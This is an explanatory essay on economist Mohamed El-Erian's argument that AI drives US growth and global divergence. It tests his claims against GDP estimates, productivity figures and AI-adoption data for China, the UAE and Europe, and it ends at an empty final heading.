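# Mohamed El-Erian on AI, US economic exceptionalism and global divergence

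## El-Erian's career and the ideas behind his argument

Mohamed El-Erian is an Egyptian-American economist who worked at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), ran the bond investment firm PIMCO and headed a Cambridge college. He now comments widely on the world economy. He argues that artificial intelligence (AI) helps the United States grow faster than other rich countries, and warns that poorer countries may fall further behind if they cannot use it.

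Most of El-Erian's argument depends on four terms. Productivity is output per hour worked, so a clinic whose nurse sees six patients an hour instead of four has raised it by half. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its makers into everyday use by firms, households and public services, as when hospitals start using AI software to read X-rays. In *AI's market path will get bumpier*, a 2026 commentary on interest.co.nz, El-Erian judged the diffusion of AI very broad but shallow, because the technology had yet to penetrate deeply into the way people work.

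Convergence occurs when poorer countries grow faster than richer ones, narrowing the income gap between them. If a country's income per person starts at a tenth of the American level and grows by 5 percent a year while America's grows by 2, it reaches a fifth of the American level in about 24 years. El-Erian calls the opposite "reverse convergence". US economic exceptionalism is the tendency of the American economy and its financial markets to outperform those of other advanced countries. For example, US output might grow by 3 percent in a year when the euro area's grows by 1.

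### Training and career

El-Erian, the son of an Egyptian diplomat, studied economics at Cambridge and then earned a master's degree and a doctorate in the subject at Oxford. In *How Developing Countries Can Navigate a Complicated and Consequential External Environment*, his keynote speech at a World Bank conference in July 2025, El-Erian (2025) recalled first coming to the Bank as a summer intern in 1981 to help pay for his doctorate. In the summer of 1982, he was an intern at the IMF, which lends to governments that cannot pay their foreign bills, when Mexico defaulted.

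According to InvestmentNews' *Mohamed El-Erian named president of Queens' College at Cambridge University* (2019), El-Erian spent 15 years at the IMF and was a deputy director from 1995 to 1997. His department covered the Middle East. He was also an adviser to Stanley Fischer, the economist who joined the IMF in the 1990s as its second-in-command. In the World Bank's recording of the keynote, El-Erian puts the word "advisor" in quotation marks and says he had nothing to propose to so brilliant a man, suggesting that Fischer influenced him rather than the other way around.

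His later career was mostly in finance. The profile *Dr Mohamed El-Erian*, from GIC, the fund that invests Singapore's reserves, lists jobs at Salomon Smith Barney and at Harvard Management Company, which invests the university's endowment, and then the top post at PIMCO from 2007 to 2014. He also continued to work on development policy, and from 2012 to 2017 he chaired President Obama's Global Development Council, a group of outside advisers on American policy toward poorer countries. From 2020 to 2025 he was president of Queens' College, Cambridge. While there he published *Permacrisis* (2023), whose title means a state of crisis that does not end, with the former British prime minister Gordon Brown and the economist Michael Spence.

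El-Erian teaches at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, chairs the sportswear company Under Armour and sits on the board of the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American network of academic economists. He also holds two posts that are more relevant to interpreting his views. He is chief economic adviser to Allianz, the German insurer that owns PIMCO, and chairs Gramercy Funds Management, which specializes in emerging markets (the bonds, shares and loans of developing and middle-income countries). The Center for Global Development, a Washington research institute, lists the same posts. When Gramercy (2020) announced his appointment as chair, it said he had been an investor in the firm and an adviser to it since April 2019.

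It is hard to say which way these ties would push him. As chair of an emerging-markets firm, El-Erian has an obvious reason to speak well of emerging markets, and his warning that many developing countries may fall behind goes against that interest. But a firm that earns its fees by choosing among countries also gains if clients believe that countries are diverging, which he also argues. His argument overlaps closely with his work at Gramercy, whose *Multi Asset Strategy Leaders* describes part of his role as offering insights on how global investment trends affect emerging-market assets.

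In the keynote, El-Erian advised developing countries with large dollar holdings to diversify slowly away from American assets, which could send money to the markets where Gramercy invests. He was also advising GIC at the time, a role that ended in March 2026. When he turned the speech into a newspaper commentary, *Rethinking development in an era of upheaval*, the byline listed Allianz and Gramercy but not GIC. This doesn't show that business interests shape his conclusions, and the advice may well be right, but it is a reason to test his forecasts against data from people with no stake in them.

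Investors are also a large part of his audience. In October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *El-Erian Says AI Companies Face a Sharper Test as Market Matures* (2026), he told the business channel CNBC that growing differences among AI companies were a healthy sign, since earnings and balance sheets now help identify the firms that may endure. That is a judgment about which shares to own. It is separate from his claims about national growth, and good news for shareholders is not necessarily good news for the wider economy.

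### Mexico's default and the "Lost Decade"

El-Erian traces his interest in why countries fall behind to the summer of 1982, when he says he saw Mexico's debt crisis up close. According to the IMF's official history, Mexico mattered because it alerted the Fund to the possibility that a crisis could spread from country to country and bring down the international financial system. Other indebted economies had gotten into trouble earlier, and Mexico's problems were not the worst.

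Latin Americans call what followed the "Lost Decade". El-Erian describes it as a period of increasing poverty, massive debt overhangs and low growth. A debt overhang is existing debt so large that it holds back the whole economy. In his account, payments to creditors absorb money that would otherwise go to investment and to social services such as health and education. With less of both, the economy loses some of its capacity to grow, and slower growth makes the same debt harder to carry.

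He credits the escape to two changes. Creditors agreed to deep restructurings, which removed the debt overhangs. Meanwhile, governments across much of the developing world changed their own policies in what he calls a domestic policy revolution. He emphasizes this second change, which he thinks allowed a growing number of countries to benefit from globalization, so that for years the world economy reinforced good policy at home.

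Two papers that El-Erian wrote at the IMF less than a decade after the default support much of this account. In *Mexico's External Debt and the Return to Voluntary Capital Market Financing*, El-Erian (1991) traced the country's dealings with its bank creditors from 1982 onward. He concluded that debt-reduction operations, together with sustained and appropriate economic policies, had contributed to Mexico's return to the markets. The new financing was "voluntary" in that some investors were again lending to Mexico by choice by 1991, whereas during the crisis banks had lent new money mainly in concerted packages tied to the rescue of their old loans. El-Erian was therefore already crediting both debt relief and reform in 1991, as he did in 2025.

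El-Erian was more cautious in his papers than in the speech about how far the recovery had gone. *The Restoration of Latin America's Access to Voluntary Capital Market Financing* (El-Erian, 1991) described the return to markets as still limited, both in the sums involved and in the number of borrowers. It also proved fragile when Mexico fell into a new financial crisis in December 1994. The following year, El-Erian cited the crisis's international repercussions as a vivid demonstration of the risks of open capital markets, including herd behavior among investors. The keynote omits that episode. The omission does not weaken his claim about debt overhangs, but his 2025 account of reform rewarded by globalization is smoother than the one in his own work thirty years before.

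### The Arab economies and the fear of being left out

By the mid-1990s El-Erian was writing mostly about the Middle East and North Africa. Latin America's problem had been that foreign capital poured in and then left, whereas the Arab countries had received very little of it. His 1995 paper *Middle Eastern Economies' External Environment* put the Arab economies' share of private capital flows to developing countries at about 2 percent, and their share of international equity investment, by some estimates, at less than 1 percent.

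As a result, output per person in the region stagnated. In a pamphlet for the IMF, El-Erian, Eken and colleagues (1996) reported that the region's output grew by 3.2 percent a year between 1989 and 1994, only slightly faster than its population. Over the same years, output per person rose by 3 percent a year in developing countries as a whole and by 1.3 percent in industrial ones. The region was therefore falling behind both rich countries and other developing ones, which El-Erian would later call reverse convergence. In the pamphlet, he and his colleagues called it "marginalization". They wrote that the region could either stagnate at the edge of the world economy or integrate into it and achieve lasting growth.

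Lack of contact with the outside world did not fully explain why the region had gained so little. El-Erian noted in 1995 that exports and imports together came to 66 percent of the region's national income, the highest figure for any group of developing countries. Studies found that the Middle East was nonetheless not a likely winner from the Uruguay Round, the world trade agreement that governments had just concluded. El-Erian explained this by looking at individual countries. Most of them sold oil or one or two other products. Only Israel, Morocco and Tunisia had a significant and diversified manufacturing sector, so few others could respond when new markets opened. This is perhaps the closest his early work comes to his later view of AI, though he did not draw the parallel himself. In both cases, a country can be well connected to a source of growth and still lack what it needs to use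 it.

The remedy in these writings is almost entirely domestic reform. El-Erian and Tareq (1993), in *Economic Reform in Arab Countries*, had already reviewed the structural reforms facing governments for the rest of the decade. The 1996 pamphlet set out an eight-point agenda that included privatization, more flexible labor markets, better schooling (above all for women), stronger banks and freer trade. Fischer and El-Erian (1996), in *Is MENA a Region?*, applied the same reasoning to trade within the region. They argued that closer ties among neighbors would help mainly if each country reformed its own economy and its external policies, which it needed to do anyway to benefit from globalization.

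El-Erian (1997) argued in *Globalization and the Arab Economies: From Marginalization to Integration* that Arab countries had considerable potential and needed to integrate more fully into the world economy. He was fairly hopeful because most governments recognized the challenge, reforms were under way and some countries were already succeeding. Two months later the IMF published *Globalization and Growth Prospect in Arab Countries* (Alonso-Gamo, 1997), on much the same subject. These papers show that El-Erian was working within a shared IMF outlook as much as developing his own.

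The 1995 paper and the 1996 pamphlet are about how a region can raise its own growth, and they give little attention to inequality between rich and poor nations. The pamphlet does recommend outside aid for the poorest countries and safety nets for people hurt by reform, but it treats that harm mainly as a short-term effect of adjustment. El-Erian's view had become harsher by 2025, when he named neglect of bad "distributional outcomes" in the keynote as the first of the forces that undermined the postwar economic order.

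The evidence linking Mexico in 1982 to El-Erian's worry about AI and global inequality therefore comes from his later recollections, chiefly that one speech. The recollection also fits Latin America better than it fits the countries he knew best. In 2025 he remembered the world economy as helping developing countries during the reform years, but in 1995 he had told Middle Eastern governments that they "cannot and should not look to their external environment" for a major stimulus to growth.

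His reasoning about domestic conditions has changed much less. In the 1990s he argued that foreign trade and capital would benefit only countries with stable finances, sound banks and industries able to export. He now says AI will benefit only countries with digital infrastructure, skilled workers and regulation that leaves room for innovation.

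## The United States: how much of its faster growth comes from AI?

El-Erian credits AI with part of America's lead over other rich economies, but he has changed his view of how large that part is. In August 2024 his concern was interest rates. In October 2025 he described AI as decisive, and in 2026 he has treated it more as a boost to older strengths.

### What he has said since 2024

In August 2024, after a weak jobs report, El-Erian told Bloomberg TV that he had a "growth scare" for the first time. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, had just left its interest rate at the highest level since 2001, and he feared it would cut too late. He worried that the country could lose its exceptionalism because of this mistake (Ma, *America may lose its economic exceptionalism because of the Fed, El-Erian warns*, 2024), but the economy kept growing.

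By May 2025, El-Erian was saying that tariffs had put US exceptionalism "on pause" and that it was too early to know whether the damage was irreversible (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Top economist El-Erian says tariffs have put the era of U.S. exceptionalism*). He could accept tariffs that a government raises to win better trade terms and then lowers, but he objected to using them to raise revenue and protect industry at the same time, because a tariff collects no revenue on products it keeps out.

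Five months later, AI had become central to his argument. On October 20, 2025, he made his strongest claim about AI and American growth, telling CNBC that without AI "we wouldn't be outperforming the rest of the world", as the trade publication ThinkAdvisor reported.

At the end of that year he set out three scenarios for 2026 in *Mohamed El-Erian argues that the US economy is locked in a tense...*, a commentary on interest.co.nz:

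- In the central scenario, AI investment and resilient consumers keep growth fairly strong, but inflation stays above the Fed's target and few new jobs appear. He put the probability at no more than 50 percent.
- In the upside scenario, firms adopt AI faster than expected and combine it with robotics. Productivity rises across the economy, which booms without inflation, and the United States pulls further ahead.
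- In the downside scenario, financial instability, policy errors, election-year politics or conflict abroad cause a surge in volatility. He singled out a sudden rise in government bond yields, the interest rates at which governments borrow.

He called the second and third scenarios about equally likely. If the central one has a probability of 50 percent, that implies roughly 25 percent each, though he didn't give those figures.

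El-Erian (2026) wrote *America Should Beware of Economic Hubris* in March 2026, a few weeks into the US-Israeli war against Iran. He still expected the United States to cope better than Asia or Europe, but warned that this would not protect its poorest households from higher prices. He listed the main engines of American growth as higher productivity, ample risk capital, entrepreneurship and, until recently, a growing labor pool, and said AI investment had "turbocharged" them in the last couple of years. This is a more modest role than he gave AI in October.

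In his September 2026 commentary, El-Erian described a race between AI's potential and its side effects. After the Democrats won control of Congress in November, El-Erian (2026) asked in his newsletter, *The Weekly Look at the Global Economy and Markets*, whether Washington's "let it rip" approach to AI would survive. Three weeks later, he called the economy's resilience impressive but listed the commercial viability of the AI industry's spending plans among the open questions.

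### How AI investment turns into growth

The argument has two parts, which work at different speeds. In the first, investors willing to take large risks fund competing AI companies, which spend heavily on data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. This spending adds to demand now by paying builders, electricians and programmers, and it counts toward GDP even if the computers never prove useful.

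The second part depends on adoption. If other firms reorganize their work around AI, productivity rises and the economy can grow faster without setting off inflation, which economists call raising its "speed limit". El-Erian thinks American firms are well placed to do this because they adapt quickly, though he considers adoption still shallow.

Extra demand puts upward pressure on prices and borrowing costs, while higher productivity relieves it. A country that gets the extra demand without the higher productivity has a construction boom and more expensive loans.

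At an intermediate stage, the finished data centers also sell computing to customers. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), economists at the Bank of Italy, calculated in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that if current prices and rates of use hold, these sales could soon add to GDP on a scale comparable to the investment itself.

### A lead that predates the boom

The American lead in growth is older than the AI boom. In the IMF figures El-Erian himself uses, US growth averaged 1.48 percent a year in 2007–20, against 0.59 percent in the eurozone. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so the AI boom cannot explain that gap. In 2021–25, the period when AI investment took off, the averages were 3.27 and 2.63 percent, and the US lead narrowed from 0.89 to 0.64 percentage points.

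That narrowing is largely an accident of where the first period ends. In 2020 output fell by about 6 percent in the eurozone and about 2 percent in the United States. An economy that falls further has more to regain. If output drops from 100 to 94 and returns to 100, the return counts as growth of 6.4 percent, though output is no higher than before the slump. El-Erian's split puts the slump in one period and the rebound in the other, which overstates the American lead before 2021 and understates it afterwards.

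Moving 2020 into the second period reverses the trend. By a rough calculation, the lead then grows from 0.65 points in 2007–19 to 1.2 points in 2020–25. This increase is weak evidence that AI raised US growth, because the later period also includes the pandemic, large government stimulus and a European energy crisis.

Population growth also complicates the comparison. If one country's population grows by 0.8 percent a year and another's by 0.3 percent, the first country's total GDP can grow half a point faster even if income per person rises at the same rate in both. But population growth cannot explain the whole American lead. *American exceptionalism meets its maker* (Eichengreen, 2025) noted that the United States has also outpaced other advanced economies in GDP per person since the turn of the century.

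### How much AI investment adds to GDP

The best-known estimate comes from the Harvard economist Jason Furman, who found that US GDP would have grown at an annual rate of just 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025 if investment in information-processing equipment and software were left out. That investment made up only 4 percent of GDP but 92 percent of its growth, as Lichtenberg reported in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%* (2025).

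Furman did not conclude that the economy would have stood still without AI. Without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and other industries would have grown more. He guessed that this could have made up about half of what AI added. His categories are also broad. They include photocopiers and medical instruments, as the ING economist James Knightley pointed out in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*

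A bigger problem is that the 92 percent includes imported equipment. GDP measures what a country produces, so the national accounts subtract imports. Suppose a company spends $100 on a data center, including $60 on imported chips and servers. The accounts record $100 of investment and subtract $60 of imports, so the project directly adds $40 to American GDP. The other $60 pays for production abroad, much of it in Taiwan and South Korea, where most advanced chips are made.

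Deducting imports can remove most of AI's measured contribution to growth. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Federal Reserve Board economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) added up the growth contributions of software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then adjusted for trade in computers and parts. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), they found that AI-related spending added about 0.75 percentage points to annualized growth in the last quarter of 2025 before the adjustment and 0.14 points after it. In the first quarter of 2026, it added 0.73 points after the adjustment, about a third of that quarter's 2.1 percent growth.

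Knightley reached a similar estimate for a longer period. He estimated that computers, software and data centers accounted for 44 percent of growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026, or 36 percent after subtracting net imports. Since some of this spending has nothing to do with AI, he put AI's share at about a third. Both estimates depend on judgments about what counts as AI, because official statistics have no category for it.

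Economists disagree about whether AI investment added anything to US growth in 2025. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, put its contribution at "basically zero", largely because of imports, Gizmodo reported. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* puts it at 0.4 percentage points. It argues that the zero estimate leaves out buildings and other equipment in data centers, as well as spending on AI services that the national accounts treat as investment. Leaving out buildings matters because they are far more likely than chips to be produced in the US.

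El-Erian claimed in October 2025 that the United States would not be outperforming without AI. For that to be true, AI must contribute at least as much as the whole US lead, which averaged 0.64 points in 2021–25. Morningstar's estimate of 0.4 points would cover less than two-thirds of that lead, and Hatzius's estimate would cover none of it. If Furman is right about interest rates, AI's net effect is even smaller.

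Rising share prices explain some of the remaining gap, because richer shareholders spend more. Knightley estimated that this extra spending equals about 0.44 percent of GDP. But he attributed the entire rise in household financial assets since late 2022 to AI, and the extra spending built up over more than three years, so his estimate can't simply be added to one year's growth. Taken literally, El-Erian's claim was too strong for 2025. AI was probably one of several reasons for the US lead in growth.

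### The 2026 data and the rival explanations

Growth has since picked up. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts it at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, up from 2.2 percent in the second. But quarterly growth swings widely. Axios reporter Courtenay Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* that it was only 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025, below even the 0.7 percent that worried El-Erian in March.

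Productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter, and El-Erian saw this as a sign that the economy's sustainable growth rate was gradually rising. He may be right, but one quarter is weak evidence, and productivity growth picked up before firms used AI widely. Morningstar calculates that productivity grew by 1.9 percent a year in 2020–25, up from 1.0 percent in 2010–19, and suggests that a shortage of workers had pushed firms to invest in labor-saving technology.

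If AI were already raising national productivity, productivity growth should be picking up in the industries most exposed to it, relative to the rest. In July 2026, Soto and colleagues found that productivity was growing faster in highly exposed industries such as finance and information, but that this pattern had been fairly steady over time. They noted that individual workers do gain from AI tools in experiments, and that past technologies took years to show up in national figures. As of mid-2026, AI's effect on demand was visible in the data but its effect on productivity was not.

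El-Erian has also written about other causes of the American lead. In March he observed that successive governments had run large deficits while unemployment was low, when one would expect nearly balanced budgets. Deficit spending raises demand, just as data-center spending does, and it was doing so before the AI boom. Energy independence is another advantage. It has mattered more since the war with Iran raised prices and threatened supplies in Asia and parts of Europe, so it explains the US's relative performance in 2026 better than its long record.

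Labor supply probably mattered most in the earlier years. El-Erian says the labor pool has stopped expanding, so it explains little of the latest growth, which must come more from investment and productivity. He does not say how much each cause contributed to the lead. Judging from the estimates, AI investment probably supplied about a third of American growth in the year to mid-2026, and much less of the lead built up since 2007.

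### What could end the lead

El-Erian accepts that AI is a bubble but argues that it is a "rational" one, a term he borrowed from Michael Spence, his co-author on *Permacrisis*. He made the case in a *New York Times* essay in late 2025, which the Indian outlet DT Next reprinted as *AI is a bubble. Maybe that's OK*. If an investor puts $1 million into each of 100 AI firms, and 99 fail while one returns a thousandfold, the investor ends up with $1 billion. It can therefore be sensible to invest in all of them even though each investment is likely to lose money.

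El-Erian gave three reasons for expecting the AI bubble to burst. Some model makers will run out of money because they relied on debt or on circular financing, in which suppliers fund their own customers. Other companies have only relabeled ordinary services as AI. Outside shocks, such as new regulation or a break in the chip supply, could cause more companies to fail. He still expects the innovations to outlast the losses and the country to end up better off, as happened with railroads and the internet.

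The reasoning suits shareholders better than lenders. A shareholder in the one winner earns the thousandfold return, but a lender to that company gets only interest, which cannot cover its losses on loans to firms that fail. This is why the growth of AI debt worries Raghuram Rajan, a former chief economist of the IMF. Borrowers must make their debt payments even if their investments do badly. Rajan (2026), in *A Cold Shower for the AI Mania*, argued that better chips could quickly reduce the value of the equipment in existing data centers, and that no AI model had gained a lasting advantage over its rivals.

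Borrowing on this scale also affects people who own no AI shares. In September 2026 El-Erian argued that the largest data-center owners were competing for credit with the government and ordinary companies, just as Japan, China and other large foreign buyers had become less eager for American securities. He said this competition had helped push up interest rates, including mortgage rates.

By mid-November the government was paying 5.14 percent on ten-year bonds, and a 30-year mortgage cost 7.50 percent. Sales of existing homes had fallen in October to their lowest level in 16 years. El-Erian described this as AI borrowers crowding out housing. But he named a disappointing inflation report as the main trigger of that week's rise in yields, so AI's share of the damage is unclear. At the end of 2025 he had described the Fed as poised to cut rates, but in late November 2026 inflation was 3.8 percent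 and investors expected the Fed to raise them. The year has combined the growth of his central scenario with some of the bond-market strain of his downside scenario.

Tariffs have held back AI investment less than his May 2025 remarks might suggest, because the Trump administration exempted many of the parts that data centers need. Axios reports that AI-related products made up 23 percent of all US imports in 2025, up from 15 percent in 2023. Eichengreen sees a deeper threat to the conditions that produced the technology. He pointed to cuts in research funding, hostility to immigrants and weaker checks on presidential power, which a boom in data centers would not repair.

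El-Erian's remaining worry is a K-shaped economy, in which better-off households gain while poorer ones lose ground. In November 2025 he described lower-income consumers as "near recession" and burdened by high prices and card debt (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Top economist Mohamed El-Erian warns the AI bubble will 'end in tears'*). He said that if they have to stop spending, the trouble will spread up the income scale. AI widens the gap through the stock market, since the top fifth of households by income own 72 percent of the country's wealth, according to Federal Reserve figures that Knightley cites.

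Scarce new jobs would widen it further. Yardeni (2026) reported in *ECONOMIC WEEK AHEAD* that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 85,000, and that the government lowered its September and October figures by a combined 78,000. The cuts followed a quarter of 4.3 percent growth, and El-Erian had predicted this pattern of strong growth and weak hiring. But this is one month's data, and four weeks earlier he had praised a "blowout" jobs report. Knightley thinks AI's effect on employment is still modest. Companies cited AI in 24 percent of announced job cuts, but citing AI can also please investors.

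The most serious objection to El-Erian's account is that AI may so far have raised interest rates more than growth. Morningstar argues that if the Fed responds to the extra demand from AI with tighter policy, other spending shrinks and AI adds little to growth until it improves productivity. El-Erian concedes much of this in his remarks about housing, but he replies that the payoff comes later, once AI spreads through the economy, and that today's spending is needed to get there. In October 2026 he said broader productivity gains required progress in frontier innovation, adoption and the control of risks, and that only innovation was going well, according to EconoTimes.

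## China, the Emirates and Europe: building AI and using it

El-Erian thinks some countries are much better than the United States at using AI. In One Decision's *Will AI Upend The Global Economy?* (2025), a podcast interview from that November, he distinguished working "on" AI, which means developing it, from working "with" AI, which means using it. He said the United States still led in developing AI, but China and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were ahead in using it. He thought very few people had noticed this about the UAE.

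This ranking qualifies his confidence in the American lead, because the country that invents a technology may not gain the most productivity from it. Suppose AI makes each worker who uses it 20 percent more productive. If a tenth of workers in the inventing country use it, national productivity rises by about 2 percent. If half the workers use it in a country that bought the technology, productivity there rises by about 10 percent. The inventing country also earns profits from selling the technology, but these may not make up the difference.

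El-Erian told the podcast that even if innovation stopped where it was, getting adoption right would bring widespread productivity gains. He went further in early 2026, warning in *Mohamed El-Erian thinks that last year's economic tailwinds will give way* (El-Erian, 2026) that the West as a whole was falling behind China and parts of the Middle East in working with AI. He expected this "integration gap" to determine who dominates the next phase of global productivity growth.

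### Four worries and a missing policy

In the podcast, El-Erian said he was optimistic about AI, which he called unusual for him, but he had four worries. The first was slow diffusion, because people are so taken with the newest models that they neglect getting AI into everyday use. The second was that companies see AI mainly as a way to cut labor costs. The third was that too little was being done to limit harm from bad actors, with almost no international coordination on standards or regulation. The fourth was the financial side of the AI bubble.

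El-Erian objects to companies using AI to cut costs, and wants them to retrain workers to be more productive in their jobs. If AI lets each clerk at an insurance company handle twice as many claims, the company can dismiss half its clerks, or keep them all and take on twice the business. Its output per hour doubles either way, but if it dismisses clerks, the wider economy produces more only once they find other work. Keeping them all is profitable only if the company can find enough new customers, which helps explain why managers may prefer the cuts.

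At a Yahoo Finance conference the same month, he complained that the United States, unlike China and the UAE, had no comprehensive diffusion policy, Lichtenberg reported. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 does have a section on adoption, which recommends, for example, places where companies can test AI tools under lighter rules. But it sets no national target for how many people or firms should use AI.

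### What China and the Emirates do

In August 2025 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published an "AI Plus" plan to bring AI into research, industry, consumer products, public services and government. The plan calls for new smart devices and AI agents (software that carries out tasks on its own) to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. These targets cover devices and software, so they aren't directly comparable with the share of people who use AI. Rebecca Patterson, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York research institute, thinks China's latest five-year plan points to still more emphasis on AI. In the council's August 2026 podcast *The U.S. Is Good at Building AI, but Bad at Using It*, she added that China relies more on the public sector to fund AI, while the United States relies more on private capital.

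The Emirates started earlier, appointing a minister for AI in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. In 2025 they made AI a subject in public schools from kindergarten onward. El-Erian described their policy as getting AI into the hands of every citizen. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) attributes high AI use in the UAE, Singapore, Norway and a few other countries to early investment in digital infrastructure, training and government adoption. Public attitudes may also help. About 67 percent of people in the UAE trust AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE extends global lead in AI adoption*.

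It is hard to tell how much of this success is due to policy. Singapore, Norway and Ireland, which also rank near the top, are rich, and people in rich countries tend to use AI more. Wealth can't be the whole explanation, though, because the United States is also rich and ranks well below them. The UAE also has only about 11 million people, so its government can reach most of them more easily than the US government could reach 340 million.

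### Who uses AI most?

The data support El-Erian on the Emirates. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 70.1 percent of working-age people in the UAE used AI in the first quarter of 2026, the highest share in the world. The United States ranked 21st, up from 24th, with 31.3 percent. The worldwide average was 17.8 percent.

The available data on China go against El-Erian's view. Microsoft's estimates from earlier in 2025 put Chinese use at 15.4 percent when American use was 26.3 percent, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). The Chinese figure is uncertain because Microsoft starts from activity on Windows computers and adjusts for other devices. Coverage is also limited in parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative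 AI* (2026). Still, the true Chinese share would have to be about 1.7 times the estimate to match the American one.

There are two ways to defend his claim. China is so populous that even at 15.4 percent adoption it would have more than twice as many users as the United States. He may also have been thinking of factories more than chatbots, since his early 2026 commentary linked adoption to a coming "robotics revolution". Microsoft's figures cover only people, so they would not include a factory that runs on AI. But El-Erian cited no data for his ranking in the interview.

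Microsoft's measure also counts anyone who used a generative AI product during the period, however rarely. In February 2026 the polling firm Gallup asked 23,717 American employees how often they used AI in their jobs. Half used it at least sometimes, but only 13 percent used it daily, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (2026). American adoption in early 2026 was therefore 13, 31 or 50 percent, depending on which people a measure covers and how often they must use AI to count as users.

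### The Google study: broad but shallow

El-Erian cited a "particularly insightful and comprehensive study from Google" in September 2026 as evidence that adoption is shallow, but didn't give its title. He almost certainly meant the July study by Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*. Google's *Understanding the AI economy* summarized the study's findings on AI at work in nearly the same words as his, "broad but shallow".

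Iscenko and colleagues analyzed about 14.7 million interactions with Google's AI products from two weeks in April 2026. Software removed personal details, separated work from private use and grouped similar requests. It then matched the work requests to a standard American list of occupations and their tasks. The researchers counted an occupation as using AI if at least 50 people worldwide had used Google's AI for its tasks. The threshold for a single task was 25 people.

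AI use was "broad" by this standard because people used it in 68 percent of occupations, which employ about 88 percent of American workers. But in the median occupation where people used AI, they used it for only 21 percent of tasks. They used it for at least three-quarters of tasks in just 3 percent of occupations, including those of software testers and human resources specialists.

The study also offers, at best, mild reassurance about El-Erian's worry that companies will use AI to cut labor. In non-routine mental work, such as design or testing a hypothesis, fewer than 10 percent of conversations were attempts to hand over a whole task. People mostly asked for help with drafting, reviewing, planning and finding information. But the researchers could not classify paid use of the API that businesses use to build Google's models into their own software, and a company replacing staff with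 AI might well do it that way.

The missing business data may make AI use look shallower than it is, but other features of the method make it look deeper. The study counts a task as covered if 25 people worldwide have tried it with AI, even if millions of others still do it by hand. The 21 percent is therefore a share of the kinds of task in a job, and the share of working time could be much smaller.

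A survey of workers avoids some of these problems. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a nationally representative sample of Americans how they used AI in their jobs. They found adoption "widespread but shallow": in most of the occupations and tasks where AI was used at all, fewer than half of workers used it. They also criticized measures based on chat records, which tend to assign conversations to generic activities found in many occupations and so could make AI use look broader than it is.

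El-Erian's claim that American adoption is shallow is well supported, since two studies using different methods agree on it. But neither study measured how much AI raised output, and neither establishes whether China is ahead. Iscenko and colleagues wrote that their data did not support the idea of an adoption race strictly between the United States and China. Their rankings show that places such as the UAE do well, but they exclude China.

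### Europe's low investment and Britain's budgets

El-Erian's criticism of Europe is mostly about politics and growth, and only partly about AI. In early 2026 he wrote that the modernization advocated in the Draghi report was advancing at "a snail's pace". Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, warned in that 2024 report that the European Union was losing ground to the United States and China. He estimated that it needed an extra €750 billion to €800 billion of investment a year. El-Erian told One Decision that Europe already knew what to do but lacked the political leadership to do it.

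He was especially worried about France. Investors had begun to treat French government bonds as riskier than Italian ones, which he called unthinkable. Budget disputes had also brought down several prime ministers. He thought Europe could not make the decisions it needed without a strong France and Germany.

El-Erian accused Britain of treating its budget as "a narrow adding up exercise". The Labour government had come to power promising growth, but by November 2025 the debate was about finding £10 billion here and £20 billion there. He argued that without growth, tax revenue stagnates and public services come under more strain, so the government soon has to look for money again. He wanted a growth strategy that went beyond housing and planning to include innovation.

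Europe's record on AI is better than this diagnosis might suggest. In Microsoft's earlier 2025 estimates, 45.3 percent of working-age people in Norway and 41.7 percent in Ireland used AI, compared with 26.3 percent in the United States. France and Spain were also among the leaders by the end of the year. At work, however, Americans seem to be ahead. Iscenko and colleagues cite surveys by Bick and other economists that found a persistent gap between the United States and Europe among both workers and firms. For productivity, use at work matters more than the number of people who have tried a chatbot. The gap also weakens El-Erian's case that the United States is bad at working with AI, at least compared with Europe.

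### How much does being first matter?

Jason Furman, the Harvard economist who estimated how much AI investment added to American growth in 2025, doubts that there is a race to win. In Sweet's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), an interview with the university's newspaper, he compared AI developers to carmakers who keep raising their top speed. The best AI model matters for cybersecurity, espionage and some research, just as a car that goes 500 miles an hour matters to racing drivers, but most people will do well enough with a less capable model.

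Furman also pointed out that customers can easily switch between AI chatbots. People joined Facebook because their friends were on it, but someone who uses ChatGPT loses nothing if a friend prefers its rival Claude. He expects the United States and China to copy each other's discoveries. If he is right, a country that falls behind can catch up by buying or imitating what others have built, and El-Erian's integration gap might not last.

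Europe's experience with computers suggests that access to a technology is not enough. European firms could buy much the same machines and software as American ones, but between 1995 and 2025 output per hour rose by 85 percent in the United States and by only 29 percent in Europe. Economists have linked the difference partly to how much each made and used information technology. Furman's argument therefore weakens the idea that a country must have the best model more than it weakens El-Erian's claim that a country must use AI well.

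Patterson questioned the other half of El-Erian's ranking, saying it was premature to assume that America's lead in developing AI would last. Her co-host, Sebastian Mallaby, cited an estimate that about 37 percent of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organizations and 32 percent for American ones. Patterson did agree that America's deep capital markets are a huge advantage.

### "AI Is a Choice"

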